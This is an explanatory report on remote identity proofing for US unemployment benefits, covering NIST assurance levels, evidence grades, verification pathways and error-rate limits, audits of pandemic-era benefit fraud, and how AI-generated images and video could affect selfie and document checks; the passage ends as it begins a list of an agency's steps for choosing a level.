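# Generative AI and remote identity checks for public benefits

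## Identity proofing: who checks what, and how it can be deceived

Identity proofing is how an organization establishes, to a stated level of confidence, that an applicant is a particular real person. Banks do it when they open accounts, and government agencies do it before they pay benefits. In the United States, much of the debate concerns unemployment insurance, a joint federal and state program that temporarily pays people who lose their jobs. Claimants can file online, so the state agency that pays them may never meet them. The Digital Benefits Network's *2024 Edition* (2024), a survey of online applications by a research group at Georgetown University, found 31 labor agencies that required claimants to take active steps to prove who they were. Five more did so only in some cases, and the researchers could not tell for another 16.

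The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that between 11% and 15% of the unemployment insurance paid out from April 2020 through May 2023 was lost to fraud, according to the Winnipeg Free Press article *US tells states to deal with unemployment fraud* (2026).

The field's vocabulary comes largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US federal government. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's current rules for identity proofing, which define three levels of rigor, called identity assurance levels (IAL1 to IAL3).

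### The parties

The applicant claims an identity, and the agency, here a state labor department, decides whether to pay. A separate proofing provider usually checks that claim and reports the result to the agency. NIST calls the provider a "credential service provider" and the agency a "relying party", because the agency relies on the provider's result.

The provider in turn depends on record holders, who can confirm a name, birth date or license number. NIST's *Identity Proofing Overview* divides them into two kinds. An authoritative source issued the document or number, or has direct access to the issuer's records. Examples are state motor vehicle departments for driver's licenses and the Social Security Administration for Social Security numbers. A credible source holds information that it can trace to an authoritative source, or that it has compiled from several sources and checked for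 consistency.

Two providers dominate identity proofing for unemployment insurance. In the Georgetown survey, 23 agencies publicly named ID.me, a private company, as their provider. Only seven states were using Login.gov, a federal service run by the General Services Administration, for online proofing at that point. Use of federal checks has since grown. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 10-26* (2026) counted 22 states already using the identity checks that the department arranges through Login.gov and the Postal Service, and gave 25 other states and territories until September 30, 2026 to join. The department pays for each check for at least two years.

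### One claim, three steps

Suppose Teresa Baca, an invented claimant in New Mexico, loses her job and files for unemployment insurance online. The New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions gives every new claimant 10 days after filing to prove their identity through Login.gov, at a participating post office, or at one of 25 job centers, according to *Identity verification required for all new unemployment insurance claims*. Baca chooses Login.gov.

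To an applicant on her phone, identity proofing feels like a single form. Login.gov's help page, *Verify my identity*, tells applicants to photograph an ID, take a selfie in some cases, enter a Social Security number and confirm a phone number. The service has also accepted mobile driver's licenses since September 2026, as Kimery (2026) reported in *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*. NIST, however, distinguishes three steps in identity proofing, and a fraudulent applicant can pass one and fail the next.

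Resolution settles which person Baca claims to be. It uses her evidence (the license) and what NIST calls core attributes, which are her name, date of birth, an address or phone number, and a government identifier such as a Social Security number. New Mexico may have several Teresa Bacas, and the birth date and identifier single out one of them. At this stage she has only claimed to be that person. NIST's *Identity Proofing Requirements* states that knowing a Social Security number is not sufficient evidence of identity.

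In validation, the provider checks that the license and the details are sound. It inspects the images for signs of forgery or tampering and for the security features of a real license. It then compares the details with what record holders have on file, and NIST also requires it to confirm that the person is not dead. These checks give the provider good reason to think that Teresa Baca exists, is alive and holds a license with that number. But it has not checked who is holding the phone, so a thief with Baca's stolen license would also pass validation.

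Verification should stop an identity thief by linking the validated license to the person in the session. Usually, software or a trained employee compares a selfie with the photo on the license. NIST also lets the applicant return a code that the provider sent to a phone or postal address, sign in to an online bank account, or report the amount of a tiny deposit. These methods show control of a phone, mailbox or account, which is weaker evidence about the person when someone else has gained access to it. NIST forbids knowledge-based verification (questions that only the real person should be able to answer) at this step, but seven labor agencies were still using such questions in 2024.

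If all three steps succeed, the provider opens an account for Baca and sends a notice to an address or phone number that it has validated. The notice has to explain how to dispute the proofing, so that the real Teresa Baca can object if she never applied. With the applicant's consent, Login.gov passes her details to the state. In set-ups where claimants type their identity details into the federal system, the U.S. Department of Labor requires the state to compare the details it receives with its own records and look into discrepancies. Otherwise someone could prove one identity and collect on a claim filed under another.

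### What proofing leaves open

Identity proofing happens once, or rarely. When Baca returns each week to certify that she is still out of work, she authenticates by showing that she controls the password, phone or security key that the provider tied to her account. If an impostor got through the original proofing, even strong authentication will only confirm that the same impostor has come back.

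Eligibility is another separate question, and NIST places decisions about entitlement to a benefit outside the scope of its guidelines. A state has to decide whether Baca earned enough, why she lost her job and whether she is looking for another. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program National Minimum Weekly Work Search Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, would have states require at least five work-search activities, or an equivalent, for each week of benefits. Baca could prove her identity and still invent all five activities or lie about wages from a part-time job, and camera and document checks would not detect either lie.

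### Where the check takes place

NIST sorts proofing into four types by where it happens and whether a trained person takes part. The table shows what each would mean for Baca.

| Type | Who attends | Who controls the place and the device | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote unattended | Nobody; the process is automated | The applicant | License photos and a selfie on her own phone |
| Remote attended | A trained agent, over secure video | The applicant | A video call from her kitchen |
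| On-site unattended | Nobody; the process is automated | The provider | A kiosk |
| On-site attended | A trained agent, in the room or on the kiosk's screen | The provider | A counter at a job center |

The most common method in the Georgetown survey, used by 24 agencies, was uploading a document with a live or video selfie. According to ID.me's *Step-by-Step Guide* (2025), the company's unattended route takes five to ten minutes for someone with a smartphone, a photo ID and a Social Security number. Agencies could offer more than one method, so the survey's counts can overlap. Seventeen agencies let claimants show documents in person, eight let them do so at a kiosk, and 20 appeared to let claimants choose how to prove their identity.

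Real services also combine the types. Under the Labor Department's arrangement, a claimant who prefers the post office must first create a Login.gov account, pass an online check of some personal details, and then take a barcode to the counter. The department therefore no longer counts this route as a non-digital option, and participating states must provide a separate one.

### Kinds of fraud, and where fabrication helps

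In impersonation, the attacker claims to be another real person. With a synthetic identity, the attacker claims to be someone who does not exist, often by mixing real and false details. In a false claim, a real person uses their own name but lies about something else. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of someone who pretends to live in a state to collect a benefit reserved for its residents.

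Synthetic media (images, video or audio made or altered with generative AI) help most with impersonation. The stolen details already match the records because they belong to a real person, but the thief lacks the victim's face. NIST gives the example of a deepfake video that impersonates the person pictured on a stolen driver's license.

Verification does little to stop a synthetic identity, because someone who fabricates both the license image and the selfie can make the two match. Validation is then the harder step to deceive, since a fake image cannot add an entry to a motor vehicle department's database. How well the provider catches an invented person therefore depends on which records it consults and how hard it is to get a false entry into them.

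Claimants who lie about their wages or job searches gain little from a fabricated face, because their own face already matches the identity on the claim. Forged paperwork might support such a lie, but the agency's eligibility staff would have to catch it. Some frauds need no fabrication. NIST also lists social engineering, in which, for instance, a victim gives real identity documents to an attacker posing as an employer.

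NIST regards AI tools as a way to carry out existing types of fraud or attempt them at larger scale, not as a separate type of threat. For an agency that handles thousands of claims a week, the larger scale may matter as much as the help in carrying out each fraud.

### Two routes into the check

Fabricated media can reach the provider in two ways. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a printed photo, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker inserts false media between the camera and the system that judges the images, so nothing needs to be in front of a camera. NIST's *Glossary* applies the term "injection attack" to falsified images of identity documents as well as to forged video of a person.

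The difference matters because liveness detection, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, was developed to counter presentation attacks. It analyzes anatomical features or a person's reactions. It protects partially against injection, because the attacker must both get the false video into the channel and make it look live. NIST regards that as insufficient for all cases and describes every type of remote proofing as "in some way vulnerable". This includes video calls with a trained agent, who sees and hears only what arrives over the connection. On-site proofing is better protected because the provider owns the camera.

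NIST added controls for injection attacks and forged media to its guidelines only in July 2025. The previous major revision was in 2017.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any check makes two kinds of mistake. The false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent attempts that pass, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that fail. The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators.

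Suppose a check wrongly accepts 10% of fraudulent applications and wrongly rejects 10% of genuine ones, the highest rates NIST permits for software that judges photographed documents. If 900 of 1,000 applications are genuine and 100 are fraudulent, the check lets through 10 fraudulent applications and refuses 90 fraudulent and 90 genuine ones. Half of the applicants it refuses are honest, even though it judges 90% of each group correctly. If the provider made the software stricter, so that false acceptances fell to 5% and false rejections rose to 20%, it would let through five fraudulent applications instead of ten, but it would refuse 180 genuine applicants instead of 90.

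The provider cannot work out these rates from its own records, because a false acceptance looks like a success until a victim complains or an auditor finds it. It has to run tests with attempts it knows to be fraudulent, and the results hold for the kinds of fraud in the test. NIST requires face-matching software to make no more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons. That limit covers mistaking one person for another, but it offers no protection against a fabricated video of the right person, which the software should match. NIST says that comparing faces does not by itself prevent forged or injected media.

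*AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) reports that Chad Bungard, an official in the Social Security Administration's inspector general's office, sees the government adopting AI to fight fraud and criminals adopting it to commit fraud. The provider receives image files and some typed details from Baca's phone. From these it infers that a physical license lay in front of a camera and that a living woman with the same face was holding the phone. That inference was reasonable while convincing fakes were difficult to make, but it is unclear what a remote check proves once images, video and voices can be fabricated.

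## How pandemic benefits were stolen, according to the audits

The fullest evidence on how people steal benefits online comes from audits of US unemployment insurance during the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020 Congress created emergency programs on top of the regular state benefits. *Pandemic Unemployment Fraud in Context* (Weidinger and Simon 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, puts total payments through September 2021 at about $900 billion. Auditors, mostly at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, have since tried to establish how much of that money went to criminals and how they got it.

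### How much went to fraud

The 11% to 15% fraud rate that GAO estimated for the pandemic years amounts to between $100 billion and $135 billion. Because GAO could not examine every claim, its staff drew a sample of payments, compared them with other federal databases and reviewed them for signs of fraud, according to GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023). To extend the results to all 53 state and territorial programs, GAO used imputation, which fills gaps in the data with estimated values. It also built an econometric model of claims and economic conditions. It used a 95% confidence interval to account for the sample's size and design, since a sample may by chance contain unusually many or few fraudulent payments.

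A confidence interval does not account for the risk that a reviewer mistakes an honest payment for a fraudulent one. The Labor Department questioned both the sample and the reviewers' judgment. In August 2023 it told GAO that the model "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023). The Washington Times (2023) reported that Brent Parton, a senior department official, argued that GAO had extrapolated too far from a small number of cases and had really estimated "fraud risk". GAO replied that it had counted a payment as fraudulent only when it found several indicators of fraud or the recipient was dead. Reviewers had also checked the sampled payments by hand more than once. GAO thought it had, if anything, missed some fraud.

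The complaint about sample size is the weaker part of the objection, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but does not by itself push it upward. The point about "fraud risk" is stronger, because GAO's own reviewers decided what counted as fraud in the sample, without a court ruling on each payment. How much that matters depends on how reliably a combination of indicators identifies fraud.

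The states counted far less fraud than GAO estimated. From March 2020 through March 2023 they reported $55.8 billion in overpayments, of which they classified $5.3 billion as fraud. They had recovered $1.2 billion of the fraudulent payments, less than a quarter of what they had identified and about 1% of GAO's estimate.

The gap between $5.3 billion and $100 billion is partly due to how states count fraud. A state's figure includes only payments that its staff have investigated and recorded as fraud, and cases involving stolen identities are the hardest to record. The inspector general's auditors asked ten states about this for *ETA Needs to Improve Its Oversight of States' Efforts* (2026). (ETA is the Employment and Training Administration, the part of the Labor Department that oversees unemployment insurance.) Minnesota told them that it recorded an overpayment to an impostor only if an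 investigation later identified the impostor. Hawaii reported no fraudulent overpayments for 30 months in a row in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA), the new program for self-employed people and others whom regular unemployment insurance did not cover. However, states report identity theft in that program separately.

States also waived repayment of some of the money. Federal rules allow this for honest mistakes but not for fraud. The title of one audit listed on the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OIG Pandemic Response Portal* refers to millions in overpayments "improperly waived, including fraud".

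Other published totals measure different things. In testimony to Congress, also titled *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), GAO put fraud at more than $60 billion seven months before its main estimate. It applied a fraud rate from the regular state program to pandemic spending and warned that the result should be treated with caution. According to RealClearPolicy's *Up To $135 Billion In Pandemic Unemployment Fraud* (2023), the inspector general used a rate of 8.57% and arrived at $76 billion. The Labor Department's figure for 2022 was only $2.2 billion, but GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding* (2023) notes that it excluded the emergency programs, where much of the fraud took place.

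The largest figures are for improper payments, which include honest errors, underpayments and payments with too little paperwork to judge, as well as fraud. These figures include the inspector general's estimate of at least $191 billion and the 35.9% rate that the Labor Department reported for PUA. According to RealClearPolicy, about half of that 35.9% consisted of payments that reviewers could not determine to be valid. The department said that people should not treat the rate as an estimate of fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance Fraud* quotes GAO's conclusion that none of the available measures "completely and reliably" captured the extent of the fraud.

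### The $45.6 billion in suspect payments

These totals don't show how the thefts worked. The inspector general came closer to an explanation by searching the states' claims data for warning signs. The office's alert to the Labor Department, *Potentially Fraudulent Unemployment Insurance Payments in High-Risk Areas Increased to $45.6 Billion* (2022), covers claims paid between March 2020 and April 2022. The office sorted the suspect payments into four groups and removed $7.4 billion of overlap.

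Claims made in more than one state were the largest group, at $29.0 billion. The office found 991,793 Social Security numbers on which more than one state had paid benefits. Claims linked to suspicious email accounts came next, at $16.3 billion and 1.7 million Social Security numbers. The accounts were with email services that hide the user's identity or that investigators had already connected with fraud.

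The other two groups, claims using the Social Security numbers of dead people and of federal prisoners, are better known but together make up less than 1% of the $45.6 billion. Thieves used the numbers of 205,766 dead people, but the payments in that group came to only $139 million. That is less than $700 per number, little more than one week of the $600 federal supplement then added to weekly benefits. Many of those claims probably paid nothing or were counted in another group's total. Claims using prisoners' numbers came to $267 million, but that figure only runs through October 2020 because the Bureau of Prisons declined to supply newer data.

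The alert calls all of this money "potentially" fraudulent. Each warning sign has innocent explanations. A person could claim from only one state for any given week, but someone who lost a job in Ohio in 2020, moved, and lost another in Texas in 2021 could lawfully have drawn benefits from both. An honest applicant may prefer an email service that protects privacy. A clerk may have mistyped a number, entering one that belongs to a dead person.

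The warning signs also miss a lot of fraud. None of the four searches would have found a claim filed once, in one state, with an ordinary email address and a living person's stolen identity. The $45.6 billion is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for fraud. In September 2023 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General added another warning sign, claims by people aged 100 or older.

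### What the states confirmed

To investigate the warning signs, the inspector general hired two accounting firms, which audited four groups of flagged claimants one at a time: those with claims in several states (2025), those using dead people's Social Security numbers (2025), those with suspicious email accounts (2025) and those using federal prisoners' Social Security numbers (2026). For each group, the inspector general chose the ten states that had paid the most per flagged claimant and picked 160 to 185 claimants from them in total. The firms asked each state whether it had found those claims to be fraudulent.

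| Group | Payments flagged | Claimants tested | Share of their benefits that states confirmed as fraud | Share of the confirmed fraud that fitted the warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in several states | $29.0 billion | 181 | 25% | 13% |
| Suspicious email accounts | $16.3 billion | 168 | 14% | 74% |
| Federal prisoners' numbers | $267 million | 160 | 20% | 20% |
| Dead people's numbers | $139 million | 185 | 52% | 43% |

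In the first row, the 181 claimants received $1.6 million, and states confirmed $404,288 of it, or 25%, as fraud. People claiming in several states accounted for 13% of the confirmed fraud, and other kinds of fraud, including identity fraud, accounted for the remaining 87%.

Across all four audits, the states confirmed a little over a quarter of the money as fraud. That share cannot be applied to the $45.6 billion, because the inspector general chose the states and claimants for their risk, so they do not represent the whole country. The tested claims also all date from March to October 2020, and the auditors accepted each state's conclusions without checking them.

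Those verdicts were often weak evidence of innocence. Wisconsin officials said they had never received the inspector general's list of dead people's Social Security numbers, and Mississippi did not open its copy before the link expired. New Jersey and Virginia could not confirm whether they had received the list of claims with suspicious email accounts. Only four of the ten states in the prisoner audit had access to the Social Security Administration's prisoner data. Together, the ten states confirmed fraud involving only one federal prisoner's number, and the auditors warned that fraud involving other prisoners' numbers could have gone undetected.

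The low 13% in the first row may also understate how well duplicate claims signal fraud. The inspector general's "multistate claimants" include victims whose Social Security numbers thieves used in several states. A state that investigated such a case might well have recorded it as identity fraud, in which case the search for duplicate claims found a thief but the state filed the result under another heading.

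Still, the results support caution about any single indicator, since states found no fraud in 86% of the money in the email group. GAO's practice of requiring several indicators before it counted a payment as fraudulent therefore seems sensible, though the audits did not test it.

Criminal cases cover only a small part of the flagged claims. By September 2022, investigations by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2022) had led to charges against more than 1,000 people. In testimony in February 2023, GAO reported more than 1,200 indictments or initial charges.

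### Why the thefts succeeded

Before the pandemic, a thief needed more than a stolen name and Social Security number to collect unemployment insurance, because the state would also ask the former employer to confirm the worker's wages and reason for leaving. Stealing benefits was complicated, and the payoff was modest. Weidinger and Simon report that the category that included fraud made up less than 3% of improper payments in the two years before 2020.

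PUA covered workers such as ride-hailing drivers and self-employed hairdressers, who had no employer to confirm a layoff. State agencies also had no records of self-employment income. Congress let these applicants certify their own eligibility, and no law required states to verify PUA claimants' identities until early 2021. Larry Turner, the Labor Department's inspector general, told a House committee that nine months of self-certification had left the program "extremely susceptible to improper payments, including fraud", Federal News Network reported.

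A successful claim also paid much more than before. Through July 2020 the federal government added $600 a week to every payment, and a PUA claimant could collect for weeks back to the beginning of February 2020. Each stolen identity could therefore bring in a lump sum for past weeks as well as regular payments afterward.

Unemployment claims arrived faster than states could review them. In mid-February 2020, people across the country filed 211,000 new claims in a week. In the last full week of March, California alone received more than a million. By June the states were handling about 33 million claims a week, nearly three times the record from the 2008 recession. Just before the pandemic, federal money for running the system had fallen to its lowest level in at least 30 years. In a 2017 survey, 26 states said their systems for detecting fraud and overpayments needed improvement, and 13 called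 them adequate. Many states still used old mainframe computers, and they hired temporary staff with little training to review claims by hand.

Missing cross-matches, or comparisons of claims with other records, made this worse. In May 2020 the Labor Department strongly recommended that states compare their claims with those in other states, but did not require it. Auditors for its Office of Inspector General found that California and Florida had not implemented the comparison, and that Texas had tried but could not exchange the data. Because these are three of the most populous states, states that did run the comparison had fewer claims to check against. Federal prison records were even harder to access. In September 2022, a year after the emergency programs ended, only 11 of 53 state agencies could check claims against the Social Security Administration's prisoner data. That number had grown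 to 27 by December 2025.

Officials disagree about what to blame. Parton, the Labor Department official, pointed to years of underfunding and to Congress's decision to remove controls early in the crisis. Weidinger and Simon fault the law for not requiring income checks from the start, and add that the requirement to document identity and income came only after states had lost a great deal of money. All three see haste as part of the problem, though there was good reason to hurry because millions of people had lost their income within a few weeks.

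Checking a claim against a list of deaths or prisoners need not delay an honest applicant by much if the state is already connected to the data, but setting up that connection can take more than a year. In the prisoner audit, the Social Security Administration took an average of 150 days to approve five states' requests for the data. Three states that completed the connection took an average of 546 days. At that pace, a state that began in March 2020 would have gained access around the time the emergency programs ended.

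Washington and Maine froze new applications in 2020 while they investigated, and California stopped taking them for two weeks in September. A growing number of states hired private contractors to confirm claimants' identities.

### Where the identities came from

Self-certification let false claims through, but a thief still needed a plausible person's name to claim under. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of inspectors general who oversee the relief spending, reviewed 45 cases of unemployment insurance fraud in *Why Unemployment Insurance Fraud Surged During the Pandemic* (2024). The perpetrators had used a stolen identity in 35 of the cases, and two or more people had worked together in 29. In the largest case, a ring near Atlanta took more than $30 million. A healthcare worker in the ring had sold the others details from patients' records.

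Stolen identities may be more common in the 45 cases than in fraud as a whole, because investigators are more likely to notice a ring that files hundreds of claims than one person who lies about a part-time job. But other evidence also suggests that identity theft was common. The Washington Times article on GAO's estimate describes a shift from individuals who exaggerated their own claims to syndicates that filed many applications in other people's names. The Secret Service told the committee early in the pandemic that international criminal organizations had filed fraudulent claims in all 50 states.

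Fraudsters also used stolen Social Security numbers to get loans from two pandemic business programs, the Paycheck Protection Program and COVID-19 Economic Injury Disaster Loans. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Pre-Award Vetting Using Data Analytics Could Have Prevented Over $79B* (2025) estimates that applicants to these programs and unemployment insurance used more than 1.4 million Social Security numbers that were potentially stolen or invalid. The estimate is based on a random sample of 662,000 identity records from the three programs. The report concludes that checking applicants' identity records before payment could have prevented more than $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments. That total covers all three programs and overlaps with the Labor inspector general's findings, so it cannot be added to the $45.6 billion.

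### Which checks were missing

The inspector general's four groups mix claimants who lied about their circumstances under their own names with claimants who impersonated someone else. The table separates the two kinds of fraud where the difference changes the answer.

| What happened | Check that would have stopped it | Would the thief have needed forged media? |
|---|---|---|
| A person claimed in several states under their own name | Comparison with other states' claims | No. The person's face and documents were genuine |
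| A thief claimed in several states on a stolen number | Comparison with other states' claims, from the second claim onward. For the first claim, proof that the applicant owned the identity | Only for a state that asked for photographs |
| A thief filed from a suspicious email account | A flag on the address, followed by a check of the applicant's identity | Only if that check relied on photographs |
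| A thief used a dead person's number | Comparison with death records | No. A forged image would not have changed the record |
| A prisoner claimed under their own name | Comparison with federal prison records | No. The prisoner's identity was genuine |
| A thief used a prisoner's number | Comparison with federal prison records | No. A forged image would not have changed the record |

Even a working comparison between states detects a problem only when a second claim uses the same Social Security number, so a thief who files first collects benefits until the real worker applies. The match then flags the real worker's claim, and someone has to work out which applicant is the impostor. An email flag is weaker still, because it only identifies claims for staff to investigate.

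A selfie check would not have stopped people who claimed under their own names. It could have stopped many of the impostors, including some in the rows where a record comparison would also have worked. The table's four groups leave out the hardest case, in which a thief uses the identity of a living person who is not in prison, once, in one state, with an ordinary email address. Comparing the claim with death records, prison rolls or other states' claims would not flag it. The state would need to establish that the applicant was the person named, and if it did that with photographs, a thief would have a reason to forge them.

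### What the audits imply about generative AI

The audits don't show how much of the loss involved fabricated images or video, because the inspector general sorted claims by Social Security number and email address, not by how the thief had passed any identity check. A payment obtained with a doctored license photo would appear in the data as identity fraud or not at all. The audits also offer limited evidence about generative AI because the emergency programs closed in September 2021, and image generators that ordinary people could use became common only in 2022.

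The audits show that criminals could steal on this scale without generative AI. Where a state asked for a name, a birth date and a Social Security number, a thief could buy everything the form required. Checking claims against death or prison records would have worked equally well whether or not the thief had an image generator.

Unlike in 2020, most labor agencies now require claimants to prove their identity, often with a selfie, so a thief with the same stolen details may also have to produce a matching face. The pandemic losses are therefore a poor forecast of what forged media will cost, but a better guide to the supply of stolen identities. In the email group alone, the inspector general flagged claims on 1.7 million Social Security numbers. Even if only a fraction were stolen, criminals had far more identities than they would need for a large fraud, and for many of those identities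 the remaining obstacle is a check that the applicant is the right person.

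## What the identity assurance levels require

The difficulty of impersonating a claimant depends on which checks the provider has to run and how well it has to run them. In the United States, the usual reference for these checks is SP 800-63A-4, the July 2025 identity proofing guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues. Each of its three assurance levels builds on the one below.

### What each level should stop

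An online service that doesn't need to know who its users are can skip identity proofing. IAL1 is the lowest level of proofing. It targets attacks that criminals can easily repeat on a large scale, such as using software to file many applications with stolen personal details, and it should also catch invented identities. The provider collects one piece of evidence and checks the applicant's details against records, but does not have to compare faces.

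IAL2 should also stop targeted attacks, the use of stolen documents, simple social engineering and what NIST calls "basic evidence falsification". The applicant can still complete every step from home.

IAL3 guards against advanced falsification, more advanced social engineering, and repudiation, in which someone later falsely denies having enrolled. The applicant has to attend an on-site session with a trained agent, in person or at the provider's kiosk. The provider keeps a biometric sample, such as a facial image or fingerprint, to confirm later that it is dealing with the same person.

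NIST gives no test for telling basic falsification from advanced. This is a problem because generative AI tools are, as Temoshok and colleagues put it, "increasingly effective and available". A forgery that once required a specialist may now take an ordinary user a few minutes, and it is unclear whether NIST would still count it as advanced. An agency therefore can't tell from the description of IAL2 whether the level should stop a particular deepfake, though the detailed requirements are a better guide.

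### Fair, strong and superior evidence

NIST grades identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. The grade depends on how carefully the issuer checked the person, how well a provider can confirm that the evidence is genuine, and whether the evidence helps link the identity to the applicant.

Fair evidence comes from an issuer with formal procedures for confirming identity. Examples include a bank account, a mobile phone account, a student card, or a food assistance card with a photo. Strong evidence must include a facial image or another biometric, and its issuer must follow written procedures under regular public or regulatory oversight. Physical driver's licenses and tribal photo identification cards qualify as strong evidence.

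Superior evidence must also contain data that the issuer has signed cryptographically, and the issuer must have enrolled the holder in an attended session. US passports and mobile driver's licenses can be superior evidence, but a passport counts as superior only if the provider verifies the digital signature on the data stored inside it. If the applicant only photographs the passport, the provider can treat it as strong evidence at most.

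At IAL2, the provider has to collect one of these combinations:

- one fair and one strong piece of evidence
- two strong pieces
- one superior piece

Teresa Baca, the fictional New Mexico claimant, could meet the first requirement with her driver's license and her phone account. If she had superior evidence, the provider could rely on the issuer's digital signature on her personal details instead of comparing them with outside records.

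IAL3 accepts the same combinations of evidence as IAL2, so an applicant who moves up to IAL3 doesn't need better documents. The extra protection comes from the on-site session and the biometric sample.

The grades describe types of documents, not the copy an applicant submits. A forged image of a driver's license therefore looks like strong evidence, and the provider has to detect the forgery during validation. For a signed credential, the provider can test the signature mathematically, and a convincing picture doesn't help an attacker pass that test.

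### Three pathways through IAL2

After validating the evidence, the provider has to verify that it belongs to the applicant. NIST offers three pathways for this at IAL2. The table shows what each accepts for each strength of evidence.

| Pathway | Fair evidence, such as a phone account | Strong evidence, such as a physical license | Superior evidence, such as a mobile license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-biometric | The applicant returns a code sent to a validated address or phone, or a trained person compares the applicant's face with a photo | The applicant returns a code sent by post, or a trained person compares the face with the photo | Same as for strong evidence |
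| Digital evidence | The applicant returns a code, reports the amount of a tiny deposit, or logs in to the account | The applicant logs in to an account related to the evidence | The applicant unlocks the credential on a device and presents signed data |
| Biometric | Software compares a live face or other biometric with the evidence or the issuer's records | Same | Same |

The name "non-biometric" is misleading, because the pathway can still include a face comparison. NIST uses the term for methods without an automated comparison, so it covers an employee comparing a selfie with a license photo.

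A provider has to verify the applicant's ownership of every piece of evidence in a remote session, but only of the strongest piece at a staffed counter. Baca's remote check must therefore link her to both the license and the phone account. A code sent to her phone can verify the phone account but not the license. To verify the license with a code, the provider would have to send it to a postal address that an authoritative source has validated. NIST lets providers combine pathways, so she could also take a selfie for the license and enter a phone code for the account.

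The pathways differ in their exposure to synthetic media. A remote face comparison, whether by software or a person, relies on images from the applicant's device. An account login or mailed code does not use such images, so a fabricated face does not help an impostor at that step. However, NIST acknowledges that family members and other close associates can intercept mailed codes.

NIST requires providers to design pathways that give comparable assurance overall, record which one each person followed and make that information available to the agency. Without that record, an agency that receives an "IAL2" result doesn't know whether the provider compared the claimant's face, checked a login or mailed a letter. If criminals found a way through one pathway, the agency would struggle to identify which past approvals to review.

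### The error rates that NIST permits

The guidelines set numerical limits for some of the automated checks. In a false match, software mistakes one person for another. In a false non-match, it fails to recognize that two images show the same person.

| Check | What the rate measures | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Document validation | Fraudulent documents that the system accepts | At most 10% |
| Document validation | Genuine documents that the system rejects | At most 10% |
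| One-to-one face or other biometric comparison | False matches | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| One-to-one face or other biometric comparison | False non-matches | At most 1 in 100 |
| Search for an applicant among all enrolled people | Searches that wrongly return another person | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Liveness detection during remote capture | Spoofs, such as a mask or a photo, that the system accepts | Below 7% |
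| Detection of forged or manipulated media | Forgeries that the system misses | No limit |
| Detection of forged or manipulated media | Genuine media that the system flags | No limit |

The face-matching and document error rates measure different things, so their limits aren't directly comparable, even though the face-matching limit is a thousand times lower. Testers measure document errors on fraudulent documents, but they usually measure false matches by comparing images of different people who aren't trying to look like anyone else. A false match rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore doesn't mean that only one impostor in 10,000 will succeed.

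Where sex, age or skin tone affects the software's accuracy, NIST also requires that no group's error rate be more than 25% higher than the overall rate. For instance, if the software fails to match 0.6% of genuine applicants overall, it may fail to match at most 0.75% of those in any one group.

NIST limits the share of spoofs that liveness detection may accept, but not the share of living people it may reject. Staff who compare faces or inspect documents need training and a yearly assessment, but NIST sets no maximum error rate for them.

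It also sets no limit for the process as a whole. Suppose a provider's document check passes 10% of forgeries and its liveness check passes 7% of spoofs. If the results of the two checks were independent, 0.7% of attackers who needed to beat both would get through. But an attacker who is good at one kind of forgery may well be good at the other, so the real share could be higher. This calculation leaves out other safeguards, such as record checks.

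The most important gap for remote checks is that the requirements set no minimum score for detecting forged media. Providers must analyze submitted media for signs of forgery, test their detection software against available examples, and document how often it misses forgeries. A provider whose software missed half of the forgeries in its test could still meet the testing requirement if it documented the result and made it available to agencies on request.

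Temoshok and colleagues don't explain why they set no limit. One plausible reason is that a percentage measures performance only against the forgeries used in the test, and forging tools change quickly. The same objection applies to the spoof limit, but NIST requires testers of liveness detection to follow an established international standard. NIST's presentation *Digital Identity Guidelines Rev 4* (2025) lists deepfake detection and protection against injection as continuing research.

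The disclosure rules are also weaker for forged media. Providers must publish their test results for face matching and document validation, while agencies have to ask for the miss rates of forged-media detection. Independent laboratories or research institutions must periodically test the biometric software, but NIST only recommends independent testing for document validation.

An agency could fill some of these gaps itself. NIST recommends that agencies write fraud-control requirements into their agreements with providers, and it requires agencies to review those controls periodically. A state could, for example, demand a maximum miss rate on a test set that an independent laboratory updates every few months. The state would have difficulty finding a laboratory whose forgeries resemble those that criminals use.

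### Earlier and foreign standards

Older reports use the same level names with different meanings. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the 2017 revision introduced separate levels for identity proofing, authentication, and federation, in which one organization passes login results to another. Under the 2017 version of IAL1, the provider did not have to link a user to a real person. The 2025 revision calls that "no identity proofing" and uses the name IAL1 for a level that requires identity checks.

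In 2017, IAL2 required a physical or biometric comparison between the applicant and a photo, according to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2024). The 2025 revision lets applicants reach IAL2 through a mailed code or an account login instead, but it also requires providers to have a fraud management program, check death records and look for forged media. The revision also introduces applicant references, people who can vouch for an applicant's identity or circumstances.

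Britain's counterpart is Good Practice Guide 45, or GPG 45, which scores five things: the strength of the evidence, whether the evidence is genuine, whether the claimed identity has a history of activity, the identity's risk of fraud, and whether the identity belongs to the applicant. Different combinations of scores produce low, medium, high or very high confidence, so a stronger score in one area can make up for a weaker one in another. NIST does not require a comparable activity check, though it recommends checking how long a phone or other account has existed. The European standard ETSI TS 119 461 is for companies that prove identities for services such as electronic signatures, not specifically for benefit agencies. Its 2025 version has a baseline and an extended level and permits remote proofing at both, whereas NIST reserves its highest level for on-site sessions.

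### How an agency chooses a level

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* sets out a five-step process for the agency that runs an online service:

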